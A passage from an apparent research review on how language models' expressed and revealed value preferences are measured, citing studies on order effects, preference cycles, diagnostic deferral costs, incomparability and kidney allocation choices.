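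The models had to answer "A" or "B", so this test can't detect pairs that a model doesn't rank. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. They averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication, but it makes it hard to accept the ten-to-one figure as a measure of what the model values. A neutral answer could mean either that the model values the lives equally or that it doesn't rank them. Asking it to compare 11 lives in one country with 10 in another would help distinguish these two possibilities.

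Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted five models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and those they express in long ones.

In later studies, the models' choices had consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on their choice. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). But several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the trend for choices between work tasks was no longer significant. Wang and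 colleagues prefer to include these models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for deciding whether someone could exploit a model, but a habit of picking the first option is weak evidence of what the model values.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let four language models diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. They asked each model how probable the illness was, then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained its choices. If these penalties are 1, 5 and 0.5, for instance, a consistent model defers whenever the probability is between 0.1 and 0.5.

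The best-fitting costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. Including a probability in the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but it also made the models act as if deferring had a higher cost. A utility function that describes a model's choices well under one wording of the prompt can therefore fail to describe them under another.

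Measured preferences also do not always carry over into other behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect.

Models have also had trouble telling which comparisons to leave open. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models incomplete rankings and asked questions that the rankings didn't always settle. When comparing bundles of items, the models almost always supplied a rule of their own, preferring the bundle with the best single item even when it held only that item and the other held 20. On pairs of single items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave an answer when the ranking didn't settle the matter, while GPT-5.2 and an open model from OpenAI often called items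 incomparable when it did.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models the kidney choices and let them choose a coin toss instead of a patient. People often chose the coin, but the models rarely did, even after several changes of wording. Training four small open models on human answers made them choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.
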